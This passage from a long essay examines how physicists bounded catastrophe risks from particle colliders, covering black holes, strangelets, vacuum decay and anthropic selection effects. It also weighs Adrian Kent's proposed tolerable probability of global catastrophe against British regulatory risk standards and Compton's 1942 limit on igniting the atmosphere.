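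They also compared the two growth rates directly. Under the same law of gravity, a black hole takes about 19,000 times longer to consume the Earth than to consume a white dwarf. If white dwarfs have survived for a billion years with black holes inside them, the Earth would last for trillions.

Neutron stars are much denser than white dwarfs and would stop any such black hole within about a tenth of a millimetre. But their magnetic fields are so strong that many cosmic rays would reach the surface with less energy than an LHC collision. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by the field. This argument works if enough of the cosmic rays are protons, which was uncertain in 2008. As Johnson observes, neutron stars were helpful but not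 definitive, and the observational proof depended on the eight white dwarfs. Ellis and colleagues were less guarded and cited both kinds of star as "very robust empirical evidence".

The layers are well chosen because when one fails, another tends to get stronger. If black holes cannot evaporate, they probably keep their charge and stop inside the Earth and the Sun. If gravity is strong enough for them to consume the Earth quickly, they should already have destroyed the white dwarfs. But this last step assumes that anything that could destroy the Earth would also destroy a star.

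### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, a month before the LHC started, Rainer Plaga posted *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, which argued that a black hole might devastate the Earth without harming a white dwarf. Plaga considered metastable black holes, which radiate very weakly when they are small and more strongly as they grow. In his example, one trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation then pushes matter away hard enough to prevent further growth. From then on, it converts everything it swallows into radiation with a power of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of the sunlight the Earth receives, or 12 megatons of TNT every second.

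Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would give off about 6 × 10¹⁹ watts. Astronomers would not notice it, because that is 10,000 times less than the star normally loses as it cools, and the black hole would need more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume it.

Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), twelve days before the start-up. A black hole of the size Plaga assumed would emit about 0.1 microwatts by the standard formula, 10²³ times less than he claimed. They said he had used the relation between mass and radius for ordinary four-dimensional gravity, which does not apply to such an object. A four-dimensional black hole of one kilogram would be about 10⁻²⁵ centimetres across, while his was about 10⁻⁵ centimetres. They added that their white-dwarf bounds would hold even in his scenario, because radiation could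 not be shown to stop a black hole growing inside such a star.

In a later version, Plaga answered that he had used a formula from a 2002 model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, not the standard one. In that model, the power rises with the mass. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether the model is right, and Giddings and Mangano found it implausible for black holes this large.

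Casadio, Fabi and Harms then calculated, in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), that a black hole from the LHC would evaporate before it grew dangerous. Plaga objected that they had assumed an extra dimension about a micrometre in size, although experiments had not ruled out sizes up to 44 micrometres. He calculated that their model permits catastrophic growth if the dimension is larger than about 15 micrometres.

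Plaga's scenario has a weakness, because a white dwarf would collect many of these black holes. Each would add 1/10,000 of the star's normal heat loss, so 10,000 of them would double it. At Giddings and Mangano's production rates, a star could collect that many within a few million years. Plaga suggested in a footnote that the black holes would merge until only a few remained, but said this needed further study. He also assumed that gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV. By 2016, LHC searches had raised the minimum for this energy to about 3.5 TeV, according to Sokolov and Pshirkov's *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

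The reply did not address another of Plaga's objections. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes with masses at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because the theory is not reliable below that. Plaga pointed out that the LHC might make lighter ones, and that these might pass through a white dwarf. This limits the proof, though it gives no positive reason to expect danger. CERN nevertheless tells the public that the reply showed Plaga's conclusions to be inconsistent.

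Plaga proposed precautions for running the LHC and did not ask CERN to abandon it. He wanted CERN to raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two and check for danger signs before each increase. He also wanted it to analyse more than the planned one in ten million collisions, and to stop the machine if a metastable black hole appeared.

### What RHIC's data added on strangelets

The supernova bound on strangelets is far weaker for the LHC than for RHIC. Ellis and colleagues instead argued that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet. By 2008 they could support this with eight years of RHIC data.

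The particles from RHIC's gold collisions, including rare ones with three strange quarks, fit the thermal model at a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, and a strangelet would break apart at some tens of billions of degrees. A strangelet also needs surplus baryons, and RHIC's data confirmed that these are spread more thinly as the collision energy rises.

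The data were also evidence against strangeness distillation, which needs a slowly cooling plasma. The plasma at RHIC expanded at about half the speed of light and broke up within 10⁻²³ seconds.

Two assumptions behind the lunar bound also gained support. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same thermal model described the results. This made it more reasonable to treat iron collisions on the Moon as a substitute for gold collisions. The particles produced also had a spread of speeds at least as wide as the 1999 reviewers had assumed for strangelets. That evidence is indirect, because no one has been able to measure a strangelet, but it replaced some of the review's theory with observation.

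Ellis and colleagues noted that a thousand lead collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of the thermal model. According to CERN, the first results confirmed the main ingredients of the strangelet argument in 2011.

### A verdict without a probability

Ellis and colleagues repeated the 2003 conclusion that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. They neither estimated nor bounded the probability of catastrophe, and they named no tolerable level. To get a probability from a layered argument, someone would have to judge how likely each layer is to fail, how correlated the failures would be and, as *Probing the Improbable* stresses, how likely the reasoning itself is to be wrong.

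The conclusion also applies only to the LHC's energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the black hole analysis for CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider, which could reach 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out stable charged black holes because white dwarfs would stop them at any relevant energy. With seven or more dimensions, neutral black holes would again take longer than the solar system's lifetime to consume the Earth.

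Sokolov and Pshirkov found "some loophole" in the case of six dimensions. White dwarfs rule out dangerous neutral black holes only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, but the new collider could make them even if that threshold were nearly 14 TeV. Better data on cosmic rays would barely improve the white dwarf limit, mainly because heavier black holes would pass through the star without stopping. Neutron stars could stop them, but the available data gave an even lower limit, of about 4 to 5 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov expected that measurements of high-energy cosmic neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not slow, could close the loophole. Until then, the case against neutral black holes in that range depends on theory, chiefly the expectation that they would evaporate.

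## What the survival of the Earth and Moon can prove

Every version of the cosmic-ray argument relies on something that still exists, such as the Moon, a white dwarf or the present vacuum. The strength of this evidence depends on how unlikely survival would be if the collisions were dangerous, and on whether anyone could have been alive to observe the destruction.

### How confident the lunar bounds are

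Each lunar bound in the RHIC review is the probability at which the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far would be one. In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent pointed out that this is a weak test. If the expected number of rare, independent events is λ, the chance that none happens is e^(−λ). If the risk were exactly at the bound, λ would be 1, and the Moon would still have had a 1/e, or about 37%, chance of surviving.

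A common statistical standard, 95% confidence, rejects a hypothesis only if the observed result had a chance of 5% or less under that hypothesis. For the Moon, this requires a λ of about 3, which makes the bound three times weaker. For 99% confidence, λ is 4.6.

| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Published bound | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
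| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A factor of three matters much less than the choice of row, which can change the bound by a factor of 500,000. The percentages also hold only if the physical assumptions are correct. Kent argued in 2000 that no bound comes from data alone, and that anyone who relies on a very small bound needs to be equally sure of the assumptions behind it.

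The same arithmetic may explain why the reviewers first described a one in 10,000 bound as comfortable. On the assumptions behind that figure, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would have been about 10,000. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), or a decimal point followed by more than 4,300 zeros. Kent guessed that the reviewers thought a number so small would also exclude much less likely disasters. But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the probability of disaster. If RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would fall to one and the Moon's chance of survival would rise to 37%.

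The supernova bound compares a predicted rate of explosions with an observed one, so it has no confidence level of this kind. It depends instead on Dar and colleagues' judgement that astronomers could not have overlooked a 50% increase.

### Why a bound is not a licence

Dar and colleagues also arrived at their claim that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years by setting the expected number of disasters at one, which treats the average wait for a disaster as a period of safety. They did the same for a slower disaster, where their bound was 100 times weaker, and wrote that RHIC could still run safely for five million years.

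If the risk were equal to the main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of disaster would reach one in a million after 500 years and 1% after five million. A society willing to accept only one expected death would have to stop RHIC after about a month if it had no other evidence of safety.

That does not mean RHIC would become dangerous after a month. If negatively charged strangelets cannot exist, it could run forever without causing this disaster.

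### The selection effect

Another problem is that nobody could have observed the destruction of the Earth. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) considers a case in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be destroyed before intelligent life evolved. The few observers who existed would live on exceptionally lucky planets and, like us, would find no such disaster in their past. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence.

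The vacuum-decay bound is the most exposed to observer selection bias. Jaffe and colleagues put it at 2 × 10⁻³⁶, by far the tightest bound in their review, but the evidence was our own existence, and no observer could have found otherwise.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a fact that even survivors would find different in a more dangerous universe. They chose the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, surviving observers would mostly live on planets that formed much earlier, because regions that had to last longer would seldom survive. They turned this into a bound as follows:

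1. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang. It came from simulations that allow for the build-up of heavy elements and for damage from exploding stars.
2. They assumed that a disaster strikes any given region once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts until time t is then e^(−t/τ). Multiplying the number of planets by this factor gives the formation dates that survivors would find.
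3. They calculated the chance that a survivor's planet would have formed as late as the Earth or later, and rejected values of τ that made this chance too small.

The calculation does not depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, as long as it takes equally long on planets that formed early and late. The chance of surviving that period is then the same for every planet, so it cancels out.

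Tegmark and Bostrom found that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They assumed, based on the RHIC review, that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. They divided one disaster per billion years by 1,000 to get an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

For vacuum decay, the factor of 1,000 is extremely cautious. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, so a limit of one disaster per 1.1 billion years allows about 12 in that time. Dividing 12 by the 10⁴⁷ natural collisions in the RHIC review, and multiplying by RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹, gives a bound of about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵, only 12 times weaker than the original. If the formation-date argument is sound, the selection effect exposed a gap in the reasoning but makes little practical difference to the bound.

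Tegmark and Bostrom expected errors of 10% to 20% from several simplifications, including a constant disaster rate and the model of planet formation. They thought a better calculation would change the limits only modestly. But the method treats the Earth as a random draw from all the planets with observers, and the Earth is the only such planet it can use. *Probing the Improbable* cautions that the corrected figure would not hold if either this kind of reasoning or the planet-formation model is wrong.

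The formation date also gives no evidence about a hazard that destroys only finished planets. A strangelet cannot convert a planet that does not yet exist, so planets that form late are no more likely to be destroyed than planets that form early. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore needed the date mainly for vacuum decay, which can destroy a region of space before it contains any planets.

### Is our own survival really such weak evidence?

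The main objection is that survivors in a very dangerous universe would not usually have a long history. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, examined this for the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. In one of their examples, a species needs a million years on average to start making scientific observations but goes extinct after a thousand years on average. Almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed typically do so within about a thousand years, so their record is short. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. When observers arise through a single chance event, correcting for the selection effect weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

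If observers can arise only after several chance steps in a row, survivors have a longer record. With two steps, the typical record in the same example is about 2,000 years. By the same reasoning, if intelligent life required ten such steps and disasters struck every 10,000 years, typical observers would live on a planet about 100,000 years old, far younger than the Earth, which is 4.6 billion years old.

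Survival loses all its value as evidence only if observers take a fixed time to arise and the record of survival is no longer than that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible for early humans, because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change. The idea is harder to dismiss for a planet, which must cool and develop complex life before anyone can study its past. Some part of the Earth's 4.6 billion years was probably needed before observers could exist, and survival through that part is not evidence about the disaster rate.

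*Against Anthropic Shadow* altogether rejects the correction for "anthropic shadow", the idea that we underestimate disasters that would have prevented us from existing. Its example is a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. People who see a blue sky would, on average, misjudge how frequent catastrophes are. But the colour adds no information about the risk beyond the historical record, so they should not adjust their estimate because of it.

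The analogy is disputable because people can see a sky of the wrong colour but cannot observe a past in which they never existed. Those who consider a theory less credible when it makes observers rare can treat the Earth's survival more or less as ordinary evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom instead ask what observers would see, given that some exist. Evidence that does not depend on which approach is right is more useful, and it is available for some of the hazards.

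### Evidence from other planets and stars

Strangelets and black holes could destroy other bodies and leave us alive to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see intact planets around other stars, and many stars more than ten billion years old. The selection effect does not bias this evidence unless destroying one of these bodies would also have destroyed life on Earth.

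The Moon may fall under that exception. Dar and colleagues expected the conversion of ordinary matter to release several million electronvolts for each proton or neutron, which for the whole Moon comes to more than 10³⁷ joules. If this energy came out quickly as light and debris, the share reaching the Earth would be far more than enough to sterilise it. In that case, the Moon's survival is partly something we were bound to observe. If the conversion would be slow or release its energy harmlessly, the Moon's survival is still better evidence than the Earth's own.

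Evidence from distant stars avoids this selection effect, because we would still be here to see the explosions if strangelets were blowing up stars in other galaxies. The supernova bound for RHIC and the white-dwarf argument for the LHC both rely on such evidence.

Seeing distant stars intact tells us nothing about how often vacuum decay happens. The destruction spreads at the speed of light, so we could not see it before it reached us, and every star would look intact however often the vacuum decayed elsewhere. (A chain reaction that spread more slowly would be visible as growing dark regions.) The remaining evidence is the Earth's formation date, physical theory, and our own survival, whatever weight that deserves.

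### What decades without an accident add

RHIC ran for 25 years without destroying the Earth, but this proves little, even before any correction for the selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' basic method puts the chance of surviving t years at about e^(−μt), where μ is the probability of disaster in each year.

| Assumed probability of disaster per year | Chance of 25 years without one |
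|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9975% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999975% |

RHIC's 25 years without a disaster do not exclude, at 95% confidence, even a one in ten chance of disaster each year. Adding the LHC's years since 2008, including its shutdowns, gives about 43 machine-years and lowers the upper limit on the risk to roughly 7% a year. To exclude a risk of one in a billion a year, a collider would have to run for about three billion years without a disaster. Someone who initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be zero or one in a billion would, after RHIC's 25 years, put the chance that it is zero at 50.0000006%.

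Counting collisions instead of years does not solve the problem. Before RHIC started, Dar and colleagues noted that the Earth had survived NA50, a CERN experiment that fired lead nuclei at a stationary lead target. RHIC would need 100 years to produce as many collisions as NA50 did, which implies that NA50 produced about 2 × 10¹². Surviving that many collisions limits the probability of disaster to 1.5 × 10⁻¹² per collision, at 95% confidence. Even if NA50's collisions had been as dangerous as RHIC's, which had over ten times the energy, that limit would still allow a 26% chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years.

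If a collider programme runs without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of disasters in an identical second programme is three. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take three billion earlier programmes of the same size, all without an accident. Physicists therefore had to use natural collisions, despite the assumptions needed to compare them with a collider's.

The selection effect further weakens the safety record as evidence, since nobody would have survived a collider that destroyed the Earth. RHIC's detectors provided better evidence about strangelets, because physicists could have survived to report measurements that contradicted the thermal model.

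## Kent's tolerable probability of global catastrophe

Deciding whether to switch on a collider requires both a bound on the risk and a judgment about how large a risk is tolerable. The physicists who reviewed RHIC either took that judgment for granted or declined to make it. Kent tried to derive a tolerable risk from the limits that governments already set for smaller dangers. He concluded that the probability of catastrophe should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a quadrillion. If the lives of future generations count too, the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

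Kent asked only whether the bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars were reassuring on their own, and set aside the theoretical arguments against strangelets. He wanted people to publish carefully argued opinions on what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, so that the answer would no longer depend on the personal instincts of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted. He did not expect everyone to agree on one number.

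### From a probability to a number of deaths

The argument begins with the test of whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the bound. The test applies even though the reviewers believed that the true risk was zero or close to it, because that belief came from theory, and anyone who needs it to feel safe is not relying on the bound. Kent accepted that theory and bounds might be convincing together even if neither was enough alone. But he knew of nobody who had published such a case, and he warned that the two are not independent, because some of the assumptions behind the bounds come from theory.

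Multiplying each bound by a world population of six billion gives the expected number of deaths. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120, and the weakest lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000. The strongest lunar bound, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, gives 0.12, the same as about a one in eight chance of killing one person.

Álvaro De Rújula, who had helped derive the supernova bound and led CERN's panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a number by the world's population, according to a New Scientist article that Kent cites. It is easy to see why. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and most people ignore risks of that size. Kent replied that nobody can judge a risk by its probability alone, since a one in 1,000 chance of losing a dollar is better than the same chance of losing a million. He justified the multiplication with two principles of risk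 analysis:

1. People are normally risk-averse. They would rather accept a certain loss than a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to make a profit.
2. Each further death is at least as bad as the one before, so *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one.

If both principles hold, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The expected number of deaths is then a lower bound on the harm, and a more risk-averse society would judge the harm to be greater.

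The first principle is easier to doubt. A one in 50 million chance of RHIC killing everyone would almost certainly leave everyone unharmed, so preferring that gamble to the certain deaths of 120 people is not an obvious mistake. But someone with that preference would need another way to account for the size of a disaster. Otherwise, they would treat a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone the same as a one in 50 million chance of killing one person.

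Kent set separate thresholds for negligible and acceptable risks. For a risk to be negligible, expected deaths must be well below one, so the probability of catastrophe must be well below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A risk is acceptable only if it would be acceptable to kill the expected number of people for certain. He guessed that most people would set that limit for RHIC somewhere below about ten deaths, and he thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Ten deaths correspond to a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole programme, and the supernova bound is 12 times higher. The first version of the paper, *A critical look at catastrophe risk assessments* (Kent, 2000), was stricter and set the ceiling for an acceptable risk at one expected death.

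The appeal to political approval is persuasive for a physics experiment, but societies tolerate predictable deaths from things they value more. In the late 1990s, the use of gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, or nearly 40 people. The figure comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace and industrial hazards.

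### Scaling up a radiation standard

Kent used British rules on nuclear waste to get a yearly limit. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a solid waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵, and called for continued efforts to reduce it until it was below 10⁻⁶. A separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year covered unlikely natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries. These figures apply to the people most at risk because of where or how they live, usually a group of a few to a few hundred.

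The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent therefore read the policy as a refusal to accept more than a 10⁻⁶ yearly risk of killing about five, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. An accident that kills six billion people produces the same number of expected deaths if its probability is

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year

He rounded this to 10⁻¹⁵. Because of risk aversion, he treated it as a ceiling and wanted the actual bound to be far lower.

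Kent's inputs are less precise than his result suggests. The figure of five deaths is his own summary of a typical case, and he used the risk level at which the Board would stop asking for improvements, which is a tenth of its absolute limit. If the accident killed a group of 300 and the limit were 10⁻⁵, the same arithmetic would give a tolerable probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³ a year, 500 times higher than 10⁻¹⁵.

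In 2000, Kent gave the limit as 10⁻¹⁵ without specifying a time period, and later added "per year". Over RHIC's planned ten years, that addition raises the total limit tenfold, to 10⁻¹⁴.

The strangelet bounds would have been inadequate under any of these adjustments. The strongest lunar bound is 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, which is four times the tolerable probability even on the loosest reading.

### One person's risk or everyone's

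A much larger uncertainty arises because the radiation standard limits individual risk, the chance that a given person is harmed, and does not become stricter as more people share the danger. Applied directly to a disaster that kills everyone, it would allow a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year, because each person would then have a one in a million chance of dying. Kent's limit is a billion times lower entirely because he scales it by the number of deaths.

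Whether RHIC's risk counts as tolerable depends on which of the two readings is used. Spread over ten years, the weakest lunar bound is exactly 10⁻⁶ a year, which only just meets the individual limit, so every strangelet bound would meet it. None would meet Kent's limit, because even the strongest bound is 2,000 times too high.

HSE also uses the figure of one in a million a year. It considers a person's risk of death below that level broadly acceptable, and would not normally let an activity expose a member of the public to a risk above one in 10,000 a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that UK nuclear regulation uses the same two figures, and that AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of limits on the probability of harm.

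If the upper figure applied to extinction, it would allow 600,000 expected deaths a year and a 1% chance of extinction every century. HSE did not intend individual limits to be used alone. It pointed out that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable when added up across the population. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for societal risk, the chance of one accident that kills many people. It considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

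That number came from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous installations stood next to a residential population. After reports to Parliament and some improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that level.

Safety engineers extend such a criterion with an F–N curve, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumes a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. An accident with ten times as many deaths must then be ten times rarer:

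*F* = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*) = 0.01/*N* a year

For six billion deaths, this gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹² a year, or one in 600 billion.

The extrapolation spans a factor of 120 million, from the 50 deaths for which HSE set the criterion to six billion, and HSE warned that it might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The answer also depends heavily on the slope. If the tolerable frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit would be 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

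No one should therefore treat 1.7 × 10⁻¹² a year as official policy on extinction. The calculation does support Kent in one respect, because regulators also demand lower frequencies for accidents that kill more people. The two results still differ by a factor of 1,700 because they start from different criteria. HSE's is the highest risk that ministers would tolerate from an existing industrial complex, while Kent's is a target for nuclear waste disposal. The inspectors' guidance sets the broadly acceptable level a hundred times below the intolerable one. Extending that level in the same way gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, only 17 times Kent's limit.

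HSE also noted in its guidance that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it preferred to compare expected deaths. This weakens the risk-aversion argument for going far below 10⁻¹⁵, but not the case for 10⁻¹⁵ itself, which Kent obtained by counting every death equally.

Another view is that looking for a number is a mistake. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If extinction is one of these risks, its tolerable probability is zero, and no experiment that might conceivably cause it could go ahead.

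### Future lives

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. To put a number on this loss, Kent supposed that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth remains habitable, about another billion years. He assumed a steady population of ten billion and lives of 100 years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁷ lives

That is about ten million times the number of people alive today, so he divided the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million to get 10⁻²² a year. He left out migration to other planets, which could make the total far larger.

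Kent found some support in the radiation rules, which require at least as much protection for future people as for people alive now. But those rules protect future people from harm from buried waste. They do not count it as a loss if someone never comes to exist, and the step to 10⁻²² depends on counting it as one. Kent saw this difficulty and asked who would suffer the loss. He answered that both the people who would never live and those of us left without descendants would, though he conceded that each idea has problems.

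He suggested that readers could test their own view more simply by comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet fit for life. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on future lives. Readers who don't think so need not go below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent thought that people had debated the question too little for him to know which view most people held.

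For those who do count future lives, the limit depends on a guess about how many there will be. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, calls Kent's guess highly conservative and cites a range of 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴ future people. By Kent's method, the low end of that range gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁸ a year and the high end gives 10⁻⁵⁹.

The limit also depends on the other dangers humanity faces. If humanity had a one in 10,000 chance of dying out each year from other causes, it would last another 10,000 years on average. About 10¹² people would then be expected to live in that time, and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁷. A new risk is therefore least tolerable when the future is otherwise secure. This dependence makes 10⁻²² much less firm than 10⁻¹⁵, and Kent claimed only that a respectable case could be made for a limit so low.

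### Is the standard too strict?

Kent discussed several replies he had heard from colleagues. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a risk above 10⁻¹⁵, though they could not make that risk negligible.

Another reply is that the standard is utopian and would stop many ordinary activities besides colliders. A commenter on *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the LHC, went further and argued that every action, and even doing nothing, has some minute chance of leading to disaster. On this view, a ban on anything above that background level would rule out anything new or large-scale.

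That is a good objection to a limit of zero, but Kent did not propose one. He noted that regulators already widely use limits of 10⁻⁶, and saw no obvious reason why careful work could not reduce the risk from a specific mechanism to many orders of magnitude below that. For RHIC, he thought that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have produced much tighter bounds. In his view, physicists would have to accept it if some interesting experiments were delayed or never took place.

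The collider reviews give mixed evidence on whether this is realistic. The bound on vacuum decay at RHIC, 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over ten years, would satisfy even the limit that counts future lives. For strangelets, the supernova bound would have to improve by a factor of two million to reach 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent said he would reconsider if someone identified real cases in which the policy was impossible to apply. Nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of the global ecosystem may be such cases. His own paper lists them as man-made extinction risks that are not necessarily small, and it is hard to imagine anyone showing that their probabilities are below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He concluded that society underestimates how bad such risks are, but a critic could equally conclude that no society holds itself to his standard.

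Another reply is that people value more than survival. Individuals take up dangerous pleasures because avoiding every small risk would make their lives poorer, and perhaps the same is true of the species. Kent granted that this was arguable. He answered that public policy counts lives because people share that value more widely, and hold it more strongly, than most other values, and that nobody had built a consensus around an alternative. The comparison with individuals is also flawed because most of the people a collider might kill have no say in whether it runs, whereas climbers choose to take their own risks.

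### The asteroid test

The reply that officials seem to have taken most seriously compares the new risk with a natural one. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and the impact could plausibly wipe out humanity. Kent put the resulting extinction risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. On this argument, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a more cautious version, far below that. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed this test as a way to justify the RHIC bounds, including in a memo to Brookhaven's director in February 2000.

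The supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, twice the limit. The strongest lunar bound is well below the limit, and the weakest is 1,000 times the limit.

Kent reported that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable and that equally thoughtful people found it irrational. He agreed with the second group. People are not normally entitled to impose an avoidable danger on others just because an unavoidable natural one exists. Almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered the ones it caused. The asteroid danger is also not wholly unavoidable, since scientists were already considering ways to defend against it.

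These are strong points against using the test to permit a risk, but comparison with natural risk has a precedent in regulation. HSE defends its broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year partly by noting that it is extremely small next to the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime and is thus 10,000 times larger. If a man-made extinction risk had to be 10,000 times smaller than the asteroid risk, the limit would be 10⁻¹³ a year. That would put a number on "very small compared with", and all four strangelet bounds would exceed it.

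The table compares the standards, using a population of six billion. The four bounds are the supernova bound and the three lunar ones, each spread evenly over ten years.

| Standard | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year | RHIC strangelet bounds that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit for a member of the public, applied to everyone | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 | All four |
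| Individual radiation standard, applied to everyone | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 | All four, the weakest only just |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 6 | Strongest lunar bound |
| UK limit for accidents killing 50, extended to everyone | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | None, though the strongest lunar bound is close |
| Radiation standard scaled by deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | None |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 6 × 10⁻¹³ (present lives only) | None |

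### Compton's three in a million

Long before RHIC, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe from a single experiment. In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of theorists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, his superior, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

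Compton described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published his account in American Weekly in 1959. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculations then put the chance slightly below that. AI Impacts converts his limit into about 7,000 expected deaths, based on a 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion.

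Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. After the story resurfaced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975, he replied there that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In a 1991 interview, transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he recalled working on the problem in 1942 and finding ignition incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations. Bethe thought Compton had remained afraid because he had seen neither set.

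The surviving documents support Bethe about the number. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946 and found that heated air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Kent observes that their report contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. The three were a little less definite than Bethe, because they allowed that burning might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work.

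In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) later reported new calculations by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Its physicists simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air and assumed that nuclei react far more readily than measurements indicate. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel, the laboratory's director, concluded that igniting the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

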